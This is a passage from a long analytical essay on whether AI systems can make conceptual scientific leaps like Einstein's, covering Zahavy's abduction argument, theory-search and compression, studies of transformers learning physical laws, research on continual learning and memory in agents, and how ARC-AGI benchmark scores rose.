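A model of Hla's size trained on modern textbooks would probably struggle to follow a derivation in general relativity, so it isn't surprising that one trained on Victorian text couldn't invent the theory. Levine and colleagues make a better comparison, between talkie and a "modern twin" with the same design and training compute but trained on web text. The two perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic, but talkie does worse on knowledge questions, even those a person in 1930 could have answered. A fair Einstein test also needs a modern twin. If the twin can't use relativity after reading about it, we can't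 learn anything from the old model's failure to invent it.

Bigger vintage models are coming, but the supply of old text will limit their size. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. There is even less text from before 1911, and Einstein and most of the mathematicians he relied on did not write in English. Developers may therefore never be able to run the test on a frontier-size model trained only on old text.

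### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy does not rely on these experiments. His argument starts from three types of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

- Deduction: every bean in this bag is white, and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction: these beans came from the bag, and they are white, so every bean in the bag is white.
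- Abduction: every bean in this bag is white, and these beans are white, so these beans came from the bag.

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction proposes an explanation that might be wrong, and Zahavy extends it to cover inventing a new rule as well as proposing a new fact.

His argument then runs as follows:

1. Almost no data contradicted Newton's theory of gravity when Einstein replaced it.
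2. Induction needs data, so Einstein did not reach general relativity by induction.
3. Deduction starts from axioms, so it can't have supplied the new axioms either.
4. Einstein therefore reached them by abduction, which in his case meant imagining a physical situation and how it would feel.
5. Language models handle only words and symbols, so they are "structurally incapable" of this step.
6. AI systems that simulate the physical world, and let an agent act inside the simulation, may supply it.

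The situation in premise 4 was Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Suppose a rocket pulls a sealed box through empty space at constant acceleration. A physicist inside lets go of a ball and a feather, and the floor reaches both at the same time. To the physicist they seem to fall together, just as they would under gravity without air. Einstein concluded that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish this acceleration from gravity, a claim now called the equivalence principle.

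Zahavy thinks a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and could even find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

Later evidence supports this concession. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Yale researchers checked 250 answers that physics tests had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the models. Most of the faults were in the tests. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that the experts were wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed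 with it. In the same report, the physicist Suvrat Raju says the models lack the taste to choose a question worth asking. Zahavy's argument therefore depends on what he says about the axioms.

### How much data did Einstein have?

Newton's theory fitted the known facts very well. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun moved 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted, a discrepancy that would take more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Astronomers explained it by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, near the Sun.

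The anomaly in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, would hardly affect a model trained only to reduce its average error in predicting planets. But physicists don't average their errors. They had known about this anomaly for decades, and it mattered to Einstein. Zahavy himself recounts that the 1913 equations did not give Mercury's orbit, which was one sign that they were wrong, and that the new equations of November 1915 did. Data had little to do with Einstein's first idea but helped him choose the final theory.

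A second warning sign was that Newton's theory has gravity act instantly across any distance, while special relativity rules out any influence faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find this contradiction by searching the literature, much as it finds a bug in code, but says that finding an error is different from fixing it. That is true, but his claim that Einstein had no error signal is too strong, because a search can try to reduce a contradiction between two accepted theories even when each fits its own data.

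The sealed box raises a different difficulty, which is choosing the question. Everyone knew that bodies fall at the same rate, but hardly anyone thought this needed explaining, and Einstein began by deciding that it did. 张 gives the similar example of Max Planck, whose formula for the radiation from hot objects already fitted the measurements well. Planck kept asking why, and this led him to propose that energy comes in fixed amounts. AI's record is weakest here, because people chose the question in nearly all its successes so far.

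### Discovery as compression

Zahavy's main target is a view he attributes to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a form of compression. A good theory lets you describe the observations in fewer symbols, and on this view a scientist's pleasure in discovery comes from watching the description shrink. The total to minimise is

length of the theory + length of the data, given the theory

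This is the principle behind the proposal, discussed earlier, to reward models for the shortest theory that covers the observations. Zahavy objects that compression would have favoured Vulcan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Newton's theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, general relativity takes 3,000, and each anomaly adds a 200-bit patch to Newton's theory. With Mercury as the only anomaly, Newton plus Vulcan takes 1,200 bits, far fewer than general relativity. General relativity becomes shorter only when there are more than ten anomalies, and the later ones, such as the errors in satellite clocks, did not appear until long after 1915.

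The objection works against a compressor that looks only at planetary data. One that needed to describe all of physics in 1911 would have had to change Newton's theory of gravity, because that theory contradicts special relativity. But compression alone would not have led straight to Einstein's theory. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's and agreed with special relativity. It failed because it predicts that Mercury's orbit shifts in the wrong direction and that gravity does not bend light. A search for the simplest consistent theory could therefore have found Nordström's first, then rejected it because it did not explain the 43 arcseconds.

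Zahavy also says that simplicity appears only at the end, since Einstein went through complicated wrong equations first. That is a problem for a program that accepts only improvements. Programs such as FunSearch keep many candidates, so a line of development can get worse for a while without being dropped.

### Would a search for axioms count?

A new axiom can't be deduced from earlier ones, but a program can still propose axioms, deduce their consequences and keep the ones that work. Zahavy partly accepts this, since he says that current systems could remove false assumptions by testing different subsets of them. He lists seven principles behind general relativity, which have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, few enough to search easily.

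The hard part is finding the list of principles. If the physics of 1911 contained 10,000 statements that might serve as principles, there would be about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to choose seven. Checking a billion combinations a second would take about 60 million years. A blind search is therefore impractical, and a useful one needs a proposer that can guess well which statements might go together.

Human scientists have such instincts, though they don't always come from evidence. Johannes Kepler believed for philosophical reasons that the Sun must be central. The Ruffian, a newsletter that discusses Zahavy's paper, adds that Michael Faraday's Christian faith led him to expect unity among the forces of nature, and calls such convictions search heuristics. Convictions also mislead people. Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of his day, was certain that light travelled through an invisible "ether".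 We remember the convictions that led to discoveries. An AI developer could run thousands of copies of a model with different convictions and see which ones prove useful, which human science can do only to a limited extent.

The list might also lack the right concept. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, a program that combined simple ideas and kept the interesting results. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program already implied many of its concepts. A language model starts with a far larger vocabulary. The equivalence principle needs only words that physicists already had, such as "acceleration", "gravity" and "the same". Curved spacetime is harder, but Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curvature decades before Einstein used it.

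Whether such a search counts as abduction depends on the definition. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy distinguishes two types of abduction. In the ordinary type, a person picks the most plausible explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with symptoms, and he concedes that language models can do this. In "manipulative" abduction, a person invents a cause that nobody has yet put into words, by acting on a mental model. A successful search for axioms would count as abduction if the word covers any process that returns a new explanation. It would not count if abduction means inventing an explanation through simulated physical experience, though a system without abduction in this sense might still reach the same axioms by another route.

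Models are not especially good at the ordinary type either. *LLMs Can See the Smoke* (2026) describes a test in which models work out hidden causes from their effects. When several causes interacted, the models often found only some of them. Longer reasoning seemed to help only modestly, though the paper calls that evidence preliminary. This suggests that extra inference compute alone won't fix this weakness.

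A search for theories also needs something to test its candidates against. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, notes that explaining Mercury's known orbit did less to establish general relativity than predicting something new. The theory predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian amount, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. For quantum gravity, physicists already have several frameworks, including string theory, but no experiment to decide between them. An AI could propose a better one and still have no way to show that it was right, so inventing a theory of relativity's rank may be much easier than convincing anyone of it.

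### From "not yet" to "cannot"

Zahavy's evidence supports the claim that no language model has yet made a jump like Einstein's. He makes a much stronger claim when he calls language models "structurally incapable" of one, since that covers every language model anyone might train. He gives two main reasons for the stronger claim.

A trained model can propose ideas that no training example rewarded. Training works by reducing error, and Newton's theory had almost none, but that doesn't rule out an AI inventing a theory like relativity. A model can learn skills from mathematics, physics and arguments of every sort, then apply them to a question that produced no error during training. Einstein also learned his skills on other problems before he turned to gravity.

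Zahavy's other reason is that language models have no senses, so words like "fall" have no meaning for them. This argument relies heavily on Einstein's recollections, including the remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. But people's reports of how they think are weak evidence of how they actually think, and even weaker evidence that such thinking must be done that way. Einstein had never been inside a box accelerating through space, and he worked out what would happen there from general knowledge about falling and pushing, much of which people have also written down.

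Zahavy says that only the physical sciences need physical simulation, and that mathematicians make their jumps in an abstract landscape. If so, a lack of senses shouldn't stop a language model from making jumps in mathematics. According to 张, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls the AI's disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture real conceptual progress because it introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that the AI, unlike Einstein, still combined ideas from the existing literature.

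Hla's prompt described the elevator thought experiment, which supposedly needs a body, but his model still failed. A stronger model might have got further with the same prompt, so the failure could have been due to limited ability rather than the lack of a body.

Zahavy proposes using a "world model", a system such as DeepMind's Genie that generates an environment in which an agent can act. An agent could cut the elevator's cable and observe the result. This might help, but language-model agents can already write a short physics simulation and do the same. In both cases, things fall as everybody expects. Einstein's key step was to treat this familiar result as a law about gravity, and Zahavy says that turning a simulation into axioms is the bottleneck. He does not explain how a world model would overcome it.

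### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model predicted accurately without finding the law behind its predictions. 张 dates the experiment to July 2026, but the paper appeared a year earlier.

They simulated planets moving around stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Kepler could do this too, since he knew that planets move in ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also applies to tides and falling apples:

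*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²

The force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the distance between them, *r*. *G* is a constant.

To find out which type of knowledge the model had, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little more on a few examples of the force on a planet, then had it predict the force elsewhere. Someone who already thinks in terms of gravity needs very few examples to do this. The model's predictions were badly wrong. Software that searched for a formula to describe them found a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

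Vafa and colleagues got similar results with the board game Othello. A model that understands the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position, and differently if they lead to different positions. The researchers could check both directly, and found that their models tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next. That grouping is enough to predict a legal move, which was all the models were trained to do.

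The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* reports that the orbital model had 109 million weights, roughly ten thousand times fewer than the largest language models, and that the researchers also tested well-known large models. The orbital model's results show what this training produced at this size. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the team was not asking whether models could ever make the leap, only "have they done it so far?"

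A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), found that the model failed because of how it received coordinates. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training, two neighbouring positions were as unrelated to the model as two random words. The model never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't measure distance or learn a law that depends on it.

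On a simpler problem, Liu and colleagues measured how the errors in the map change with the number of training tokens, *D*, and the number of position tokens, *V*:

error ≈ 0.52 · *V*^(1.33) / *D*^(1.15)

Doubling the data cuts the error by a little more than half, while doubling the number of position tokens multiplies the error by 2.5. At larger scales, the gains from more data slowed sharply, and a wider model barely helped. Cutting the number of tokens from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the results.

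They then made three changes. They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors did not build up, and let it see only the most recent positions. The last change made the difference between Kepler and Newton. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position follows from the last two:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*) · Δ*t*²

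Here *r* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration, which gravity determines. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. A model given only the latest positions has to calculate the acceleration, and Liu and colleagues found that such a model represented Newton's forces internally.

This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn at least one simple law of this kind. It also counts against relying on compute alone, because the fix came from better design, which falls under better algorithms in the scaling argument. But the researchers had the advantage of knowing which law they were looking for. They describe their changes as not specific to gravity, but somebody still had to guess that a short memory would help. And although the model represented forces, its output didn't include the law, so a person had to recognise it inside the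 model.

### Better predictions and new frameworks

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* generalises from cases like this, arguing that AI excels at prediction within an existing framework, while a paradigm shift replaces the framework with a simpler one whose consequences nobody has explored. It warns that unless developers deliberately change how they build AI, science could become "hypernormal", with ever better predictions and fewer new questions.

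Its main example is James Clerk Maxwell. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists described electricity and magnetism with separate laws, which Maxwell replaced with a single theory. The theory implied that waves could travel through empty space, including the waves of much lower frequency than light that later made radio possible. Asimov Press says that a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly but would never have found radio.

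That is probably right for a system that only fits measurements, since the measurements contained no radio waves. But Maxwell's step also had a logical side. In modern notation, the old law for the magnetic field *B* around an electric current *J* was

∇ × *B* = μ₀*J*

This conflicts with the rule that electric charge can't appear or vanish. Adding a term for a changing electric field *E* removes the conflict:

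∇ × *B* = μ₀*J* + μ₀ε₀ · ∂*E*/∂*t*

With the new term, the equations describe waves that travel at 1/√(μ₀ε₀). Measuring the constants μ₀ and ε₀ with coils and charged plates gives a speed of about 300,000 kilometres a second, the speed of light. A program that checked the known laws for consistency and tried extra terms could plausibly have found the new term. Maxwell found it by imagining a mechanical ether full of spinning cells. Although the ether does not exist, his method is closer than such a program to Zahavy's picture of a physical simulation.

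Asimov Press' second example is data organised around the wrong idea. The nineteenth-century physician William Farr thought bad air caused cholera, and found that deaths in London were higher at low elevations. The real cause was contaminated water from the Thames, which low-lying districts were closer to. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths well, but it would have had no data on water.

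A language model, however, would have had more than Farr's records to learn from. The London doctor John Snow argued in print in 1849 that cholera spread through water, so a model trained on the medical writing of the 1850s would have learned from both men's work. It would then have had to recognise that Snow's minority view explained Farr's pattern. That takes judgement about evidence, but it is a much smaller step than coming up with the idea of contaminated water from a table of elevations.

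The hardest part of the Asimov Press argument to answer is that a new framework can take a long time to prove its worth. Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, and Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known experiments about equally well. Einstein's won because it led to further results, including the equivalence of mass and energy. Charles Darwin's theory spread although his explanation of heredity was wrong. A verifier that scored theories on the day they appeared would have rated Lorentz's and Einstein's about equally and given Darwin's a lower score for its error. Mullainathan suggests judging AI systems on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on accuracy, which would have favoured Einstein in 1905. But simplicity would also have favoured Nordström's theory of gravity in 1913, so a machine would need to keep several rival theories for years and test them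 as evidence arrived.

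## Do AI systems lack the memory that long research needs?

Most deployed AI systems lack the memory that long research needs. Years of work change how a scientist thinks, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. It can therefore use its experience only by rereading notes. Notes help agents start faster on a new problem but have rarely led to better final results. Updating the weights during use would be closer to how people learn, but it tends to make models forget older skills.

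### What a notebook leaves out

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon asked chess players to rebuild a position after seeing it for five seconds. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game, while a beginner managed only a few. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. Years of play had changed what the master saw on the board, and a beginner would not gain that ability by carrying a book of old games. Research taste probably develops in a similar way.

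*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents in professional work, gives a definition that covers both kinds of memory. A learner has weights θ and a stored state *s*, such as notes and files. A learning procedure *U* uses experience *e* to change either or both:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

In people, experience changes the brain itself, which corresponds to θ. In the agents that companies sell today, usually only *s* changes.

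The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the lack of continual learning is a large part of why AI has not transformed office work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". (AGI is AI as general as human intelligence.) He says he spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also named the lack of continual learning as a main obstacle in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, though he thought the problems could be solved.

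### Longer contexts

A context window preserves the exact text of everything in it. Suppose a scientist reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day. Over ten years that comes to about 110 million words, or roughly 150 million tokens. The longest contexts now in common use hold about a million tokens. If they grew only as fast as the memory on each chip, by a factor of 1.5 a year, they would take about 12 years to reach 150 million.

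Computation also limits how much text a model can handle at once. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) reports that Patel therefore considers a jump from 2 million to 1 billion tokens implausible without a new design. The text would be 500 times as long and require 250,000 times as many comparisons.

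Even when the history fits, models learn surprisingly little from it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related problems in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, and scores more if it needs fewer exploratory searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers measured learning as

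gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain. Agents relied too heavily on recent problems and often stuck to early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. A longer context window would not fix either fault. A stronger model did not clearly help either. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved 19.5% of the possible gain, though the margins of error overlap.

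### Stored notes and summaries

An agent can also store records outside its context and search them when needed. Storage is cheap and the records stay exact, but the agent has to search for the right thing. An old observation may matter to a new problem because the link is not obvious, and a search for similar text would probably miss it.

Asawa and colleagues compared memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.4. Mem0, which picks out memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained about as much as keeping the full history (20.2% against 20.1%). ACE, which rewrites a playbook of lessons after each problem, gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run.

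Rewriting notes is risky because each new summary can lose information. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

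They then gave an agent full control over its own notes and tested four 2026 models on a longer series of puzzles.

| Model | Score without notes | Best score with notes | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Notes helped every model at first, but only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting score. The models merged lessons from unrelated puzzles, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Agents that could keep raw records of past attempts scored about twice as high as agents that had to summarise everything. But raw records grow without limit, so Zhang and colleagues don't think they are a permanent solution.

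Agents can also pass summaries to each other, as OpenAI's did in the Navier–Stokes run. That run lasted less than four days and had a fixed goal, so bad lessons had little time to build up.

### Changing the weights

When a network trains on a new task, it often gets much worse at earlier ones. Researchers described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. The same weights store many skills, so adjusting them for one task disturbs the others.

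In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. A typical fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could use the facts, for example by asking if a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

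When training only repeated each fact, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. The improvement depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the earlier ones. The model also kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. When a model trained by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically still had 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the statement of that fact. For single facts, though, notes work better than training. The original model got 91% of answers at least roughly right when the fact was in its prompt.

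One remedy is to make the model rehearse. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models to minimise

error on the new text + λ × change in predictions on old text

The number λ sets how strongly training preserves what the model already learned. Instead of taking old text from an archive, a language model can write text that resembles its training data. Marek and colleagues taught a very small model four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Ordinary training erased the earlier skills, but the model kept them all when it rehearsed on text it had written itself.

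A model can store only about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a small model trained on a lot of text has little room left, and new knowledge displaces old. Larger models forgot less, but rehearsal reduced forgetting much more than size did. The storage limit is a problem for cheap commercial models, because developers keep them small and train them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested somewhat larger models, up to 12 billion weights. They traced much of the forgetting to the weights that score each possible next token, specifically those for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Changing one line of the training method removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of their eight settings, while the eighth was unstable.

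These results suggest that researchers can solve forgetting, at least for facts and simple skills in small models. They don't show that a model can learn judgement from its own work. Developers can also train each new model on records of what its predecessors did. This is slower than the way a scientist learns, because the lessons of a failed experiment only reach the next model.

### Does memory lead to better research?

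In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory on five agents, using series of three to five related machine-learning problems with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and code throughout a series, and the other started each problem afresh.

Agents with memory led those without it by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by 1.2 points at the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with memory, while the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished slightly lower. Memory mainly helped agents produce a first working solution sooner. Sometimes it led them to apply an old lesson where it did not fit.

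Qin and colleagues also gave fresh agents short cards where earlier agents had written what they learned. Relevant cards made little difference to the final result compared with cards from an unrelated series, and they made GPT-5.6 Sol's result worse.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses 120 series of five assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. These scores don't isolate memory, because an agent can also fail an assignment because it is hard. Qin and colleagues' comparison with a fresh start is better evidence about memory, but its half-hour problems cover a much shorter time than a research career.

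### Sleep

Hassabis thinks AI may need something like sleep. In an interview that the Chinese site Sina published in June 2026, he said that filling a long context with everything a system takes in is wasteful, because only a small part of it is valuable. The system should extract the useful part and add it to what it already knows without overwriting that knowledge, much as the brain does when it replays the day's events during sleep. Sina summarized his view as "long context cannot solve long-term intelligence". He also told Big Technology that continual learning and better memory may be among the "one or two more big breakthroughs" that AGI needs.

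The test results support him on long contexts, since models failed to learn from histories they could read in full. Marek and colleagues' method also resembles the sleep he describes, because the model rehearses old knowledge while it learns new text. But in their experiments, people chose what the model should learn. An agent learning on its own would have to judge which experiences should change its weights. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that current models make this judgment badly even when they are only writing notes.

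Patel expects gradual progress. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

### Daydreaming

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares a model with fixed weights to a person with amnesia, and says he knows of no one who produced a major new idea without being able to form new memories. He adds that people keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes make an unexpected connection, while a language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

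Gwern suggests running a process like this in the background:

1. Software picks two stored facts at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software adds the good ideas to the store, where they can combine with others.

He argues that combining only two facts at a time is enough, because a useful pair becomes a new item that can be combined with a third fact. He cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which recombination can keep producing new ideas even though people find the easiest ones first.

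Most pairs would be useless, and Gwern guesses that daydreaming could take up to 20 times as much compute as ordinary use. He bases this loosely on the brain, whose background activity uses about 20 times as much energy as its response to an outside stimulus, according to Scientific American's *The Brain's Dark Energy*. But this activity continues under anaesthesia, so most of it is probably not a search for ideas, and the figure is a poor guide to how much compute daydreaming would need. Even a 20-fold increase would be feasible before long, because at Epoch's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, the world's capacity to run agents grows that much in about two years.

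The judge is a bigger problem. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in 100 million led to a good idea, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of the rest would accept about a million bad ideas for each good one. Gwern assumes that good ideas are easier to recognise than to produce. That is true of puns and proofs, but Bao and colleagues' survey showed that general-purpose models are poor judges of scientific ideas. Daydreaming would therefore work best in mathematics, or with a specially trained judge.

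The proofs of 2026 suggest that a model can settle open questions without lasting memory, so Gwern's premise that language models have yet to produce a breakthrough is out of date. But daydreaming is meant to find connections that nobody has thought to ask about, and the proofs are little evidence about whether models can do that.

### Memory and imagination

Hassabis's interest in memory goes back to his earlier career in neuroscience. In 2007 he and his colleagues studied people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories. As the review *From memory to prospection* describes, they asked the patients to imagine lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Healthy people described detailed scenes, but the parts of the patients' scenes did not fit together in space, and some patients could imagine only the sky. Albergotti (2026)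 reports in *The link between AI for art and AI for science* that Hassabis concluded that memory rebuilds the past and imagination recombines its pieces, apparently through a shared mechanism.

Later work complicates this. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) described two patients with severe memory loss who could still imagine new scenes. Both had lost half the volume of the hippocampus, but the rest was still active. *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) found that patients did about as well as healthy people at working out how events might have gone differently, including by recombining parts of the story.

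The evidence therefore links the hippocampus to building a coherent scene more than to having ideas in general. It is also weak evidence about AI, because a language model with fixed weights forms no lasting memories either, yet it can easily describe a detailed tropical beach, which the patients struggled to do. The 2007 study is a good reason to look for a connection between memory and creativity in machines, but it doesn't show that a model needs continual learning to be creative.

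### Is memory a matter of scale?

More hardware memory helps some substitutes far more than others.

| Substitute | Does more hardware memory help? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | yes, directly | a way to learn from what is in it |
| Searching stored records | a little | a way to find links that nobody thought to look for |
| Summaries | very little | better judgement about what to keep |
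| Updating the weights | somewhat, by allowing larger models with room to spare | training methods that prevent forgetting |

Memory is therefore a separate limit if "scale" means more chips. But the scaling argument also depends on better algorithms, and the recent work on forgetting is progress of that kind. It is still uncertain whether extra compute can make up for poor memory in the meantime.

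Qin and colleagues' results suggest that extra time can make up for a lack of memory on short problems. In one series of tests, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per problem, and memory improved the final result less when the model had more time. Given an hour, a fresh agent can rediscover most of what an experienced one remembers. It could not rediscover a lesson that took two years of laboratory work to learn, and lasting memory should matter most for lessons like that.

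A decisive experiment would need problems of that kind. Researchers could give one model a series of perhaps fifty related problems over several months, with the same compute for each of four versions:

- one that starts afresh on each problem;
- one that starts afresh but can search all the raw records of earlier work;
- one that continues with its own notes;
- one that updates its weights after each problem.

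Experts would judge each version's solutions and the question it proposed to study next, without knowing which version produced them. If memory matters, the versions that have it should pull further ahead as the series goes on. The researchers would then give the fresh version ten times the compute, or replace it with a stronger model. If that closed the gap, memory would be a way of saving compute. If the gap remained, the lack of memory would be a limit in its own right. In that case, if the fourth version also outperformed the second and third, that would show that notes can't replace learning in the weights.

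## Have missing ingredients been found before, and could AI find the next one?

Researchers have said that machines lack many abilities, of which lasting memory is the latest. On the best-documented tests of such abilities, AI systems went from near-zero to near-perfect scores in 14 months or less, using methods that people devised. AI now does much of the everyday work of AI research, but agents have so far failed at open-ended research questions. The best available estimate is that AI's help is still too weak to make progress accelerate by itself.

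### Puzzles built to resist scaling

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles helps little. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation that runs the tests says it wants them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

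The best score on the first version of the ARC benchmark rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, but *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) concluded that new ideas were still needed. It also acknowledged that a brute-force search through simple programs could have scored 49% in 2020.

The second version has harder puzzles that combine several rules. In May 2025 the best AI systems solved about 3% of them. That year 1,455 teams entered a competition that limited computing resources, and the winner scored 24.03%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). By July 2026 the best score, without those limits, was 92.5%.

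The third version replaces the grids with small turn-based games and gives the player no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, says players must explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with the median person. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games, because most people use too many moves for a full score.

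| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, same simple set-up for every model | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's own context management | no comparable score | 99.9% (September 2026) |

### What closed the gaps

In the 2025 competition, the strongest systems used refinement loops, in which they proposed a solution, checked it, revised it and repeated. They could check a proposed rule by testing whether it reproduced the puzzle's worked examples. Like FunSearch, they benefited from combining search with a verifier, and they didn't need the largest models. The cause of the rise in score from 24% to 92.5% is harder to identify, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used or how they changed their training.

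The third version gives a clearer answer because researchers ran the same models in two set-ups. In July 2026 OpenAI examined why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness (the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves) threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

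ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports top scores of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context features. Depending on how much the model reasoned, its score fell as low as 17.5% on the standard harness, but never below 96.7% with the context features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extended reasoning and good context management beat Astra with maximum reasoning and poor context management by 34 points. More inference compute helped a lot when the model had to keep rediscovering what it had known a move earlier, but barely helped when it could remember.

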